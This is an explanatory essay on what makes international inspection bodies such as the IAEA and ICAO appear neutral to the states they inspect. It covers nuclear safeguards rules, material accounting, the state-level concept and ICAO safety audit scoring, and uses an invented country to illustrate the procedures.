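# What makes an international technical oversight body seem neutral to the states it inspects

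## What international inspectors do and what it means to call them neutral

An international inspection body checks, by visits, audits or remote monitoring, whether states keep technical commitments they have made to one another, such as keeping uranium out of weapons, destroying stocks of nerve agent or supervising their airlines properly. It has no police, so its inspectors need the government's permission to enter a nuclear plant, and a finding changes a state's conduct only if that state or other states act on it. Governments therefore argue about whether the inspectors are neutral as well as about what they found. Some governments accept an adverse report and correct the fault, while others accuse the organisation of serving a rival.

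### Four organisations and what they check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civil uses to weapons. These measures are called safeguards, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires members without nuclear weapons to accept them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies that members of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention destroy their declared stocks, and it monitors the chemical industry to prevent new weapons from being made. Since 2014 it has also investigated alleged chemical attacks in Syria.

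The test-ban organisation (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of seismic and other stations that detect nuclear explosions. Its 1996 treaty has not entered into force, so a preparatory commission does this work provisionally. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets safety standards for international flight and audits whether each state's aviation authority enforces them.

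Membership gives some states a reason to doubt an inspection body's neutrality. In *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement*, a study of the three weapons bodies, Findlay (2020) points out that India, Pakistan and Israel belong to the IAEA but not to the NPT. When any of them sits on the IAEA's board, it helps judge whether other states have kept a treaty it never joined. At the OPCW, every state that judges has accepted the same obligations as the accused. The test-ban stations cover the whole globe, including countries that have not signed the treaty.

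### Inspectors find, states judge

All four organisations have two main parts, a secretariat and a governing body. The secretariat's permanent staff inspect, analyse and report, and they owe loyalty to the organisation, not to their own governments. The governing body is made up of member states and votes on budgets and rules. In the weapons organisations, it also votes on findings of non-compliance, which are formal decisions that a state has broken its obligations. According to Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement*, these non-compliance decisions are ultimately political, though technical findings can support them.

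Findlay remarks that the public often confuses the two parts, and headlines can add to the confusion. In PBS's June 2025 headline *UN nuclear watchdog censures Iran*, "watchdog" referred to the IAEA's Board of Governors, a committee of 35 governments on which inspectors had no vote.

The organisations can do little to enforce a finding. They can withhold assistance or suspend some of a member's rights, and after that they turn to the UN Security Council, which alone can impose binding sanctions. According to Findlay, the provisions are thin because states prefer to leave enforcement vague in case they become its target. ICAO is the exception, since aviation audits do not normally lead to the Security Council.

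In an invented example, a country called Veland has declared one plant, which enriches uranium to 4 per cent for power reactors. IAEA inspectors swab the equipment, and a laboratory finds particles enriched to 20 per cent. Veland's engineers reply, perhaps correctly, that they bought the pumps second-hand and that the previous owner must have contaminated them.

Veland's government can suspect bias even at this early stage. It does not know why the inspectors chose those pumps on that day, and a rival's intelligence service may have tipped them off. It may not like the inspectors' nationalities or the location of the laboratory. Under the IAEA's Statute, the agency designates inspectors only after consulting the state concerned, and the state may send its own officials along with them. These rules help with doubts about the inspectors' conduct on site, but not with doubts about why they came.

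If the inspectors reject the explanation, they report through the deputy director general for safeguards to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) lists these as numbered steps. The Statute uses "shall" for each one, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the procedure as automatic in theory. But someone still has to decide whether a few particles amount to non-compliance or to a discrepancy that calls for more questions. According to Findlay, a secretariat has the most influence and runs the most risk when it chooses what evidence to use and when to use it. Veland may well think that a friendlier country would have got another year to explain itself.

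The chemical weapons rules divide this discretion differently. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the secretariat to tell the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body, about doubts it could not resolve with the state concerned. According to Findlay, however, only a member state can formally bring a case. An accused government can therefore blame the state that brought the case first, rather than the inspectors.

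In Vienna, Veland may defend itself before the Board, and then the governments vote. Findlay compares such proceedings to an impeachment, in which the language is judicial and the process political. His example is India, which had usually been lenient towards Iran but began voting against it in 2005, while negotiating a nuclear agreement with the United States. Indian analysts widely connected the two. Timing can look political too. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 (The Express Tribune, 2026) but did not vote to refer the case until 9 September 2026 (Gauquelin and Zappei, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The Statute obliges the Board to report non-compliance but sets no date for doing so, so an accused state can ask what changed in those fifteen months and whether the change concerned its nuclear programme.

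Finally, in the Security Council, Veland faces five permanent members with a veto. If one of them is an ally, it may block any action. If none is, Veland may face sanctions that the five never have to accept themselves. The Council can also send the matter back with a demand for more intrusive inspection, and the same inspectors then return to the same plant on the Council's behalf. By now Veland may have separate complaints about the inspectors, the director general, the Board and the Council, and it is likely to make them all at once in public.

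### Three properties that come apart

People use "neutral" to mean at least three things. *Perceived neutrality* is an inspected state's belief that the body would treat any other state in the same position the same way. A state's "belief" here means what the officials who decide on access, money and votes assume, and they may not all agree. *Impartiality* is treating like cases alike, whether or not anyone believes the body does so. *Independence* is freedom from instruction or pressure by any state, funder or company.

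Most of the written rules protect independence. Staff of the IAEA and the OPCW may not seek or receive instructions from outside their organization, and member states promise not to try to influence them. The United Nations' *Standards of conduct for the international civil service* contains the same prohibition and says officials should also consider how others may perceive their conduct. ICAO adopted an earlier version of this code for its staff in 1995.

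Agreement on the principle of independence has not led to agreement on what it means. Haftel and Thompson (2006), in *The Independence of International Organizations*, complained that scholars kept assuming these organisations were independent without defining independence, let alone measuring it. Tavadian (2024), in *The international civil service*, reviewed the staff rules of 35 organisations and found that all of them accept the principle but interpret it differently.

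Tavadian also connects the three properties, and argues that nineteenth-century states wanted to cooperate but did not trust one another, so a common secretariat could act as go-between only if it favoured nobody. In this view, a secretariat needs independence to guarantee impartial work, and it loses its members' trust if it is not impartial. It is plausible that trust requires both properties in the long run. But independence does not guarantee impartiality, since inspectors whom nobody instructs can still have prejudices, and states may not trust even an impartial body.

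A state can misjudge whether its inspectors are neutral, as two more hypothetical cases show. In the first, an inspectorate applies one threshold to every state, and only Veland exceeds it. The public record then consists of a single adverse finding, against Veland, under a director general who happens to come from a rival country. Veland's officials believe they are being persecuted, though the inspectors treated every state alike. In the second, inspectors overlook discrepancies in the states that pay the most. Veland, which pays little and has nothing to hide, gets courteous visits and clean reports. It never learns of the favouritism and trusts the inspectors completely.

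When a state perceives an inspection body as neutral, it is relying on a belief about how the body treats other states, and it rarely sees that treatment because so much of it is secret. Findlay notes that the IAEA's members cannot see confidential safeguards material. There are also few public precedents. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of safeguards non-compliance in the agency's history up to that year. A government therefore mostly has to guess whether it has been treated equally.

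### How perceived neutrality can be observed

Outsiders cannot directly observe what a foreign ministry's officials believe, but they can see whether the state grants access, accepts the inspectors the body designates, pays its dues, votes for or against the body's measures, and praises or attacks the body in public. All five signs respond to trust, but also to other things.

Access is probably the most telling sign, because letting inspectors in can have serious drawbacks for a government, but it doesn't depend only on what the government thinks of them. Iran has kept inspectors away from the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States struck in June 2025, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). In November 2025, the IAEA (2025) reported that its inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites. By September 2026, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that advocates a hard line on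 Iran, described restrictions at most of the country's declared sites, with inspections continuing at the Bushehr power plant "at Russia's insistence". The same agency inspects every site, so Iran's opinion of it cannot explain why access differed between them. Damage, secrecy and Russia's wishes are more likely explanations.

Objections to particular inspectors can show more about a government's suspicions than a refusal to admit any inspectors. A government that turns away two nationalities and admits all the others has given a fair indication of whom it suspects.

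Whether a state pays its dues is limited evidence of whether it considers the organisation neutral. At both the IAEA and the OPCW, a member normally loses its vote once its arrears reach two years' contributions. A state that thinks the organisation is biased therefore has a good reason to keep paying, and a state that stops may simply be short of money.

A government's vote on a resolution reflects its alliances and its views on what to do next, as well as its opinion of the evidence. The Express Tribune reports that the September 2026 referral of Iran received 23 votes in favour and 3 against (Russia, China and Niger), with 8 abstentions. A government could have accepted every measurement in the inspectors' reports and still voted no because it expected a referral to make matters worse.

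Official statements are the easiest evidence to collect about whether a state considers the body neutral, but also the weakest. Findlay writes that states accused of non-compliance "invariably attack the credibility of the secretariat and their heads". If so, an attack reveals almost nothing about whether the government believes the body is biased, because governments that don't believe it are almost as likely to complain. Suppose governments that believe the body is biased complain 95 times in 100, and those that merely want to escape the consequences complain 90 times in 100. An observer who hears a complaint should then raise the probability that the government believes the body is biased from, say, 50 per cent to only about 51.

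Praise is also weak evidence of neutrality. When Kitsell (2025), in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, commended the IAEA's "professionalism and independence" on behalf of Britain, France, Germany and the United States, she was introducing a resolution against Iran and needed the agency's reports to be credible. Criticism from both sides doesn't prove much either. Iraq found Hans Blix, then head of the agency, too hard and the United States found him too soft, and Findlay suggests that he may have struck the right balance. That is possible, but both governments wanted something from his reports, and an inspectorate that made mistakes in both directions would hear the same complaints.

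Statements are more useful as evidence when they go against the speaker's interest or are precise about their target. Iran's mission responded to the September 2026 vote by calling it "a political resolution" of the Board. This is a complaint about the governments on the Board, and it does not show what Iranian officials think of the inspectors who take the samples.

### The competing explanations

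There are six competing explanations for why states trust some inspection bodies and not others. The first is that fixed rules create trust, because inspectors who apply a set formula have little room for favouritism. The second is that states trust a body that audits every state in the same way, including the most powerful. The third is that governments trust what they help to run, through seats on the board, nationals on the staff and a share of the budget. The fourth is nearly the opposite, that governments trust a body whose staff and money are kept as far from governments as possible. The fifth is that trust depends on whether any state can check the evidence with its own instruments and laboratories, and hardly at all on the organisation itself. The sixth, sceptical explanation is that design matters little, because states call a body neutral or biased depending on whether they like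 the result.

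## Fixed rules as the source of neutrality: nuclear safeguards

If fixed rules create trust, even a government that dislikes the inspectors can let them in. Nuclear safeguards have been a long test of this idea. Some of the governments that most disliked the prospect of inspection in the 1960s helped write the rules, which left the inspectors few choices.

### What the distrustful governments obtained

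India objected to safeguards as early as the 1956 conference on the IAEA's Statute. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme, argued there that safeguards attached to foreign aid would burden the countries that needed the aid, while countries able to build reactors and bombs by themselves would escape. The Soviet Union and its allies largely took India's side until about 1963. The system that the Board approved in 1965 was modest. As the IAEA later described it, a state accepted safeguards on specified facilities or materials, such as a reactor it had bought abroad, so that the agency could check that they served no military purpose. The text of that system, in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), opens with the agency's duty to spread the benefits of atomic energy before turning to safeguards.

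The NPT went much further. States without nuclear weapons had to accept inspection of all their civil nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear-weapon states owed no inspections. Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community opposed this arrangement in 1967, according to the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation (*Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*). Japan and West Germany were building large civil industries and feared that inspectors would pass their designs to competitors. Engineers at Karlsruhe in West Germany proposed to solve this by measuring the flow of material with instruments at a few points and showing the inspectors little else.

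IAEA members negotiated a model agreement along these lines in 1970 and 1971. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, is still the template for NPT members without nuclear weapons. A state that signs such an agreement accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, but the agreement limits what inspectors may do. They follow the material at "strategic points", where measurements give the most information about its flow. The agency may require only the information it needs, and inspectors can examine especially sensitive designs on the state's premises without taking them away. The state can reject any inspector, although repeated refusals go to the Board.

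INFCIRC/153 even fixes the form of the inspectors' technical conclusion, which must state the amount of material unaccounted for and its margin of error, leaving no room for an inspector's opinion of the government. Only the Board can take the matter further, and it must first give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. The Board can act without finding diversion if the agency is unable to verify that there was none, so a state without a bomb programme can still be reported to the Security Council because its records are very poor.

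Decades later, Russia's ambassador-at-large, Berdennikov (2014), argued in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* that this system was "by nature resistant to political or other extraneous considerations" because the amount of material and the type of facility determined the inspections in advance. From the late 1980s the agency had written criteria for how often and how thoroughly inspectors should check each type of facility. Governments rarely see how inspectors treat other states, but an official who knows the criteria can work out roughly how many visits a neighbour's reactor should receive.

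### Counting plutonium

Material accountancy is the core of the formula, and it works much like a stocktake in a warehouse. The operator divides the plant into zones, called material balance areas, and measures whatever enters or leaves each one. At intervals the operator also measures everything inside. Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports to the agency, and then weigh and sample some items themselves, chosen at random. Seals and cameras watch over material they have already measured. For each zone and period they calculate:

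material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and has 580 kg left at the end, 20 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or it may never have existed because the scales read slightly high when the material came in.

The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" to decide how much missing material matters. Its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) defines this as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium it is 8 kg. Under the agency's criteria, inspectors should detect the loss of that much plutonium within one month if it has not been irradiated, or within three months if it is in spent fuel.

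At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The 20 kg in the example is more than enough for two bombs but is well within the measurement error.

A fixed alarm threshold doesn't solve this. Suppose that the 80 kg is one standard deviation and that the errors follow a bell curve. If the agency sets the threshold at 8 kg, a plant with nothing missing will trigger the alarm in about 46 years out of 100, and a plant that has lost exactly 8 kg will trigger it in 50. An alarm is then almost no evidence of guilt. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent, the agency must set the threshold at about 132 kg. A theft would then have to reach about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, to have a 95 per cent chance of triggering the alarm.

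More frequent stocktaking helps detect sudden theft. A monthly balance covers about 667 kg, so an uncertainty of 1 per cent is under 7 kg. But someone who removes two-thirds of a kilogram each month will have 8 kg after a year, and each removal is only about a tenth of the monthly uncertainty.

The arithmetic therefore leaves a good deal to judgement, such as how many false alarms to tolerate and whether the operator's error estimates are believable. Fixed rules can settle the threshold if the agency sets it for every plant before anyone knows which one will raise an alarm. They are less useful after an alarm, when inspectors have to decide whether a particular operator's explanation about residue in the pipes is good enough.

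### What the formula missed in Iraq

Accountancy can only check material that a state has declared. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the fuel where it should have been. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors working with a special commission of the Security Council uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, with some of the work done at Tuwaitha itself. The earlier inspectors had followed the rules, and Iraq had no reason to complain about them.

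The criteria had also sent inspectors to the wrong places. Because visits depended on the amount of nuclear material and the type of plant, inspectors spent much of their time in countries with large civil industries, such as Japan, West Germany and Canada, while Iraq had few facilities to visit. Berdennikov praises the classic system without addressing this problem.

The text of the rules was only partly to blame. INFCIRC/153 gave the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards covered all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state had declared it. The agreements also allowed special inspections beyond the routine ones. The agency had not used these powers to look for secret sites, partly because its members had shown little interest in intrusive inspection. Limited routine inspections reassured honest governments about their commercial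 secrets, but also made it easier for a dishonest government to keep such sites hidden.

The Board responded in 1992 by reaffirming the agency's right to ensure that all nuclear material in these states was under safeguards. In 1995 it decided that the system should verify whether declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it approved the model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. Under the protocol, the state reports on related activities such as uranium mining, research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and inspectors can visit more places at short notice, usually 24 hours. The agency must not verify this extra information "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors therefore have to choose what to follow up, which gives them some of the discretion that INFCIRC/153 was meant to limit.

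The agency's conclusions changed too. When it has evaluated a state with an Additional Protocol and found no sign of hidden material, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. Checking the state's declared records can't establish this, because the country may have a centrifuge hall that it never declared, so inspectors have to judge when they have looked hard enough. According to the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63.

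Not all states have accepted this wider discretion. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in mid-2025, of which 144 also had an Additional Protocol. Many of the other 47 have hardly any nuclear industry, so the number of states without a protocol does not measure distrust.

### Tailoring inspection to the state

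The agency next used its wider view of each country to decide how much to inspect there, an approach it has called the state-level concept since 2004. Inspectors consider a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole, instead of applying a standard routine to each plant. The secretariat was acting on the lesson of Iraq, but it also had more to inspect without a matching increase in its budget. In the five years before 2014, safeguards came to cover 14 per cent more material and 136 more facilities and other locations.

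Analysts start by listing the technically plausible ways a state could obtain material for a bomb. The IAEA's 2014 document gives the example of a country with a declared uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. The country could take uranium from the plant, secretly make it into targets, irradiate them in the reactor to produce plutonium, and separate the plutonium in a hidden facility. The agency makes detecting each step an objective and chooses inspections to meet it. A country with the same type of reactor but no conversion plant or chemists would have different routes to a bomb, and its reactor might get fewer visits.

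Many governments found this hard to follow. The agency kept changing the name, and the Carnegie Endowment (2014) reports that some states could not tell whether "integrated safeguards" and the "state-level concept" were the same thing. The IAEA also had to clarify whether its long investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it would later use on every state. In 2012 the General Conference, in which all members sit, asked for an explanation. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) raised so many questions that the secretariat held six technical meetings and wrote the much longer 2014 document.

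In that document, issued in August 2014, the secretariat assured members that the concept created no new rights or obligations. It listed six factors for distinguishing between states, and called the list exhaustive and the factors objective. The analysis of routes to a bomb covers what a state could do, without judging what it intends. Most information would still come from the states themselves and from inspections, and the agency said it would review all information using uniform procedures. It also denied any plan to shift inspections from one group of states to another.

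Russia, the most prominent critic, was only partly satisfied. Two months later, Berdennikov called the assurances important but warned that inspections that vary by state could still be used to pressure some countries and reward the loyalty of others. He also objected to information from third parties, which could include false allegations, and wanted the secretariat to disclose where such information came from and defend it in open discussion at the Board. Finally, he argued that not all six factors were objective, because two of them, the state's cooperation with the agency and the agency's past experience there, depend on the secretariat's opinion.

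Both sides wanted to treat like cases alike but disagreed about which cases were alike. The old criteria treated two identical reactors the same, whoever owned them. Under the state-level concept the owner matters, because one owner may also have the means to turn the reactor's fuel into a weapon. After Iraq, the state-level concept is the more sensible approach for catching cheats. But Russia had a point about cooperation. A government that resists a request because it suspects bias may get a record of poor cooperation and then more inspections, which it will take as proof of bias.

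Russia's complaint is nevertheless weak evidence of what inspected states feel, since its own facilities come under a much lighter agreement. Brazil had more to lose, because it enriched uranium, accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material and had not signed the Additional Protocol. According to the IAEA's (2014) record of a General Conference committee, Brazil's delegate proposed adding a paragraph, based on the discussions of the secretariat's report, to that year's safeguards resolution. Members then adopted by consensus a resolution which, as Berdennikov quotes it, requires the state's agreement on practical arrangements for any new measures in the field. Governments that felt exposed to the inspectors' judgement had asked for more rules, as the fixed-rules explanation predicts.

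Since then the secretariat has made the concept more like a formula. Between 2019 and 2023 it revised its method for states with the broader conclusion, as described in its 2025 report. Analysts now use a model of a secret facility with standard processing times to estimate how long each route to a bomb would take. Routes of two years or less are "near term", those of five years or more are "long term", and shorter routes involving more sensitive material get more inspection. Experts from the European Commission and thirteen countries, including Russia and the United States, helped with the technical assumptions. The IAEA says the revised method allows it to "differentiate between States without discrimination".

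By mid-2025 the agency had applied the revised method to 45 states, and for almost all of them the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell. In its report, the secretariat calls the results "consistent, well documented, and reproducible", but it is judging its own work, and other governments cannot easily repeat the exercise because the plans for each state are internal. The European Union supported the state-level concept at the Board in June 2026, but many of its members already have the broader conclusion and can expect lighter inspection under the concept.

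The consensus of 2014 has not lasted. Russia's mission in Vienna announced that the General Conference of September 2026 had adopted none of its five traditional resolutions, which also guide the agency's work on safeguards (РИА Новости, *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций*, 2026). The mission did not blame the state-level concept, and because all five resolutions failed, the dispute evidently went beyond inspection methods.

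### Equal treatment under unequal agreements

The secretariat promises consistent treatment only to states "with the same type of safeguards agreement", and Berdennikov claimed no more than that for the old criteria. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, and 182 of them had comprehensive agreements based on INFCIRC/153. The other eight, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* lists them, were India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, and the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises. What inspectors look for depends on the agreement:

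| Agreement | States | What inspectors try to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 182 states | Diversion of declared material, secret production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country |
| Item-specific | India, Israel, Pakistan | Diversion of the material covered, and misuse of the facilities or equipment covered |
| Voluntary offer | China, France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | Withdrawal of material from the facilities selected for inspection, except where the agreement allows it |

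The voluntary offers began as a response to complaints from Japan and West Germany. In 1967 the United States offered to open its civil facilities to the IAEA, so that its companies would carry the same burden as their foreign competitors. The agreement came into force in 1980. Its purpose was not to detect an American bomb programme, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States keep its nuclear weapons. The IAEA has limited money for such visits and selects only a few of the facilities on offer, so the equality is largely symbolic.

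India's case is harder to defend to a state that gave up nuclear weapons. Under an arrangement with the United States that began in 2005, India divided its nuclear industry into civil and military parts and put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards. The IAEA's Board approved the agreement in 2008, and the main nuclear exporters then lifted their restrictions on trade with India, although it stayed outside the NPT and kept its weapons. Half a century earlier, Bhabha had complained about countries that would escape inspection, and now India partly escaped it. The inspectors can apply India's agreement impartially and still inspect India far less than they inspect Brazil.

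Governments can resent this inequality without blaming the inspectors for it. Brazil has long declined the Additional Protocol and pointed to the nuclear powers' failure to disarm, while Egypt has objected that Israel remains outside the NPT. Both have continued to admit inspectors under their comprehensive agreements. Their stated reasons may not be their only ones, since Brazil also wants to protect its centrifuge designs. But if they mainly thought the inspectors were biased, they would probably resist the inspections they already have.

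Among states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, the agency's results for 2025 give some evidence of equal treatment. The agency could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine because inspectors could not verify some material the country had previously declared. The EU regretted this and attributed it to conditions outside Ukraine's control, but the agency did not waive the requirement. The agency also drew no conclusions for a group of states, most of them with very little nuclear material, that still had an outdated agreement exempting them from most inspection. Nor did it draw a conclusion on material at several facilities in Iran, which complains of discrimination.

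Even old rules can leave the IAEA without a precedent. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 lets a state without nuclear weapons withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as submarine fuel, under an arrangement with the agency. No state has yet used it. Australia, which is to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help, is negotiating such an arrangement. Goodall (2026), in *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025*, told the Board on Australia's behalf that the talks were entirely within the agency's mandate. China disagrees and wants all member states to discuss the matter first. Brazil is negotiating terms for a submarine of its own. If the two countries get different terms, the IAEA will have to explain why, with little guidance from the paragraph.

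## Auditing every state alike: civil aviation safety

Nuclear inspectors examine Brazil much more closely than India because the two countries signed different agreements. The second explanation of perceived neutrality is that an oversight body asks every state the same questions. A government that sees its rivals answer them has less reason to think it was singled out. The most powerful governments also have a reason to keep the questions sensible, since they will have to answer them too.

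ICAO's safety audits come closest to treating every state alike. In 2024 its auditors spent two weeks each in China and the United States, and worked from the same list of questions they used in Benin that summer.

### From American assessments to universal audits

Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, which created ICAO, each state supervises its own airlines, and other states accept its certificates if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. For decades ICAO had no regular way to check whether they did. In 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people, and in 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing foreign aviation authorities itself. If an authority failed, its airlines could not start new services to the United States.

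The FAA used ICAO's standards, but it chose which countries to assess and imposed the penalty itself. No foreign inspector examined the FAA in return. In the mid-1990s ICAO offered an alternative programme in which a state could request an assessment and keep the results confidential. Because the programme was voluntary, a government with serious faults could avoid an ICAO assessment.

In 1998 ICAO's Assembly, where every member has a seat, replaced this with audits that ICAO describes as "regular, mandatory, systematic and harmonized". The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme began in January 1999. It first covered pilot licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness, and from 2005 also the rest of ICAO's safety standards. Until 2010 auditors visited about 40 states a year, and every member had to host them at least once in the cycle.

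Since 2013 ICAO has used what it calls continuous monitoring. States report through an online system, and the secretariat decides where to send auditors based on earlier results, air traffic volume and progress in fixing old faults. ICAO gives cost and the burden of repetitive audits as its reasons. The IAEA made a similar change when it began to tailor inspections to each state. But ICAO mainly varies how often and how widely it audits, and still takes its questions from a common list.

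### What happens in an audit

Suppose ICAO decides to audit Veland, the invented country with the suspicious pumps. They first agree on the terms. Veland's aviation authority then fills in a questionnaire about its airlines, airports and staff, and a checklist comparing its regulations with ICAO's standards. A team of auditors visits for about two weeks to read the aviation law, go through inspection files and interview officials. The auditors may also visit an airline, mainly to see whether Veland's own inspectors have been doing their job.

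The auditors present their draft findings before they leave. Veland can comment on the draft report and must then submit a plan for correcting the faults. ICAO gives other governments access to the results and publishes the scores. It later checks Veland's corrections, either on a shorter visit or from documents.

Veland has plenty of time to prepare. *SA undergoes aviation safety audit by UN's ICAO* (IOL, 2023) reports that during a 12-day audit of South Africa that year, Sisa Majola, the communications manager of the country's aviation authority, said the authority had to make sure the country performed well. Such preparation would worry a nuclear inspector looking for hidden material, but an aviation auditor can welcome much of it, because a state that writes a missing regulation the month before the visit still has the regulation afterward.

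The auditors look for eight "critical elements" of a safety system. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives these average scores for 159 states:

| Critical element | What the state needs | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft and records | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Regulations | Detailed operating rules that match ICAO's standards | 65.8 | 74.9 |
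| State system | Authorities with clear duties, enough staff and enough money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified staff | Minimum qualifications and continuing training for inspectors | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information for inspectors | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing | Checks on pilots, airlines and others before they start work | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Surveillance | Checks that they still meet the requirements afterwards | 58.6 | 63.1 |
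| Resolving safety issues | Timely action on known faults, including penalties | 55.1 | 57.1 |

Auditors assess these elements with standard "protocol questions", of which there were 790 in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024. They mark each question satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable, and calculate:

score (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

Suppose that 90 questions don't apply to Veland because it doesn't design or build aircraft. If auditors are satisfied on 490 of the other 700, Veland scores 70 per cent. If it later corrects 35 faults and ICAO confirms the corrections, its score rises to 75 per cent.

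Auditors issue a finding whenever they cannot get enough evidence that Veland complies, without having to prove that it is unsafe. Veland will therefore lose marks if its inspectors are diligent but keep no records. Each question also counts equally in the main score, whether it concerns an out-of-date manual or an airline that nobody has inspected for years. Because two countries that both score 70 per cent can have very different problems, ICAO has added a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety.

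ICAO has another category for urgent dangers, the "significant safety concern". It means that a state has let an airline or other licence holder operate below the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international flights. ICAO (2025) listed nine concerns still unresolved at the end of 2024, in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

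An audited government can also see how others have fared. Anyone can compare countries' scores in the online viewer on ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* page. Member states can also read one another's audit reports and individual findings, which the IAEA's members cannot do with safeguards files. If a state fails a question about inspector training, its officials can look up whether a friendlier country failed it too.

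### Gaps in universal coverage

By the end of 2024 ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members. The exceptions were Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. For Afghanistan and Iraq, auditors had only examined documents.

Taiwan is missing from these figures. It manages busy airspace, but ICAO has recognised Beijing as China's only representative since 1971. Taiwanese officials attended the 2013 Assembly as guests but have not received an invitation since China's relations with Taiwan worsened in 2016. The audits cover all ICAO members, but governments decide who can be a member.

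Many of the results are old. By the end of 2024, 34 of ICAO's 193 members had received no audit or other activity under continuous monitoring. ICAO carried out 36 full audits between 2022 and 2024, or 12 a year, and at that rate it would need about 16 years to audit every member. In ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the official in charge of the programme saw a clear need to explore time limits on old results. A government with recent failures can fairly object if ICAO publishes them beside a rival's score from ten years ago.

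The average score of the 159 states rose from 62.47 per cent in 2014 to 68.67 per cent in 2024. ICAO's paper for its 2025 Assembly puts the average at the end of 2024 slightly lower, at 67.71 per cent. By spring 2026 it had reached 70.4 per cent, according to the Nigerian journalist Omobola.

The same audit questions can be much harder for some states than for others. In 2024, European and North Atlantic states averaged 70 per cent on resolving safety issues, while states in West and Central Africa averaged 36 per cent. Poor countries often lose trained inspectors to airlines that pay more. Their governments may accept that the auditors are impartial and still think the standards suit rich countries. ICAO has asked a study group, set up in 2026, to consider how the programme could give small states more practical help.

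### Whether audits change what states do

Logistafrica's *Nigeria* reports that the country scored about 70 per cent with ICAO in 2023, drew up corrective plans, and reached 91.45 per cent after ICAO sent a validation mission in April 2026. A validation mission rechecks faults that the state says it has corrected, so the score normally goes up.

ICAO compared 89 pairs of successive audits between 2014 and 2024. The score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in the other 39 (44 per cent), by an average of 15.34 points. Across all 89 pairs, the average gain was 4.94 points. ICAO attributes the improvement to its programme, but it has no comparison group of similar states outside the programme, and a state with an unusually bad first result would probably have improved somewhat anyway.

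The table of critical elements gives another reason for caution. Between 2014 and 2024, the average rose by 9.6 points across the first five elements, which cover laws, organisation, staff and guidance, but by only 3.7 points across the last three, which cover what inspectors do with these. States may need to build the organisation before its work improves, but some have also learned to prepare for the audit. In air navigation, ICAO found that governments often wrote guidance for their inspectors that copied the audit questions without explaining what to verify or how.

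ICAO also notes that there are far fewer fatal accidents than it would have expected at late twentieth-century accident rates. It acknowledges that better technology and other safety measures contributed. Audits may well have helped, but their effect cannot be separated from that of better aircraft in the accident figures.

### The Council's disputes

The auditors belong to ICAO's secretariat. A Council of 36 elected states governs ICAO, and governments have fought over the Council's decisions much more bitterly than over audits.

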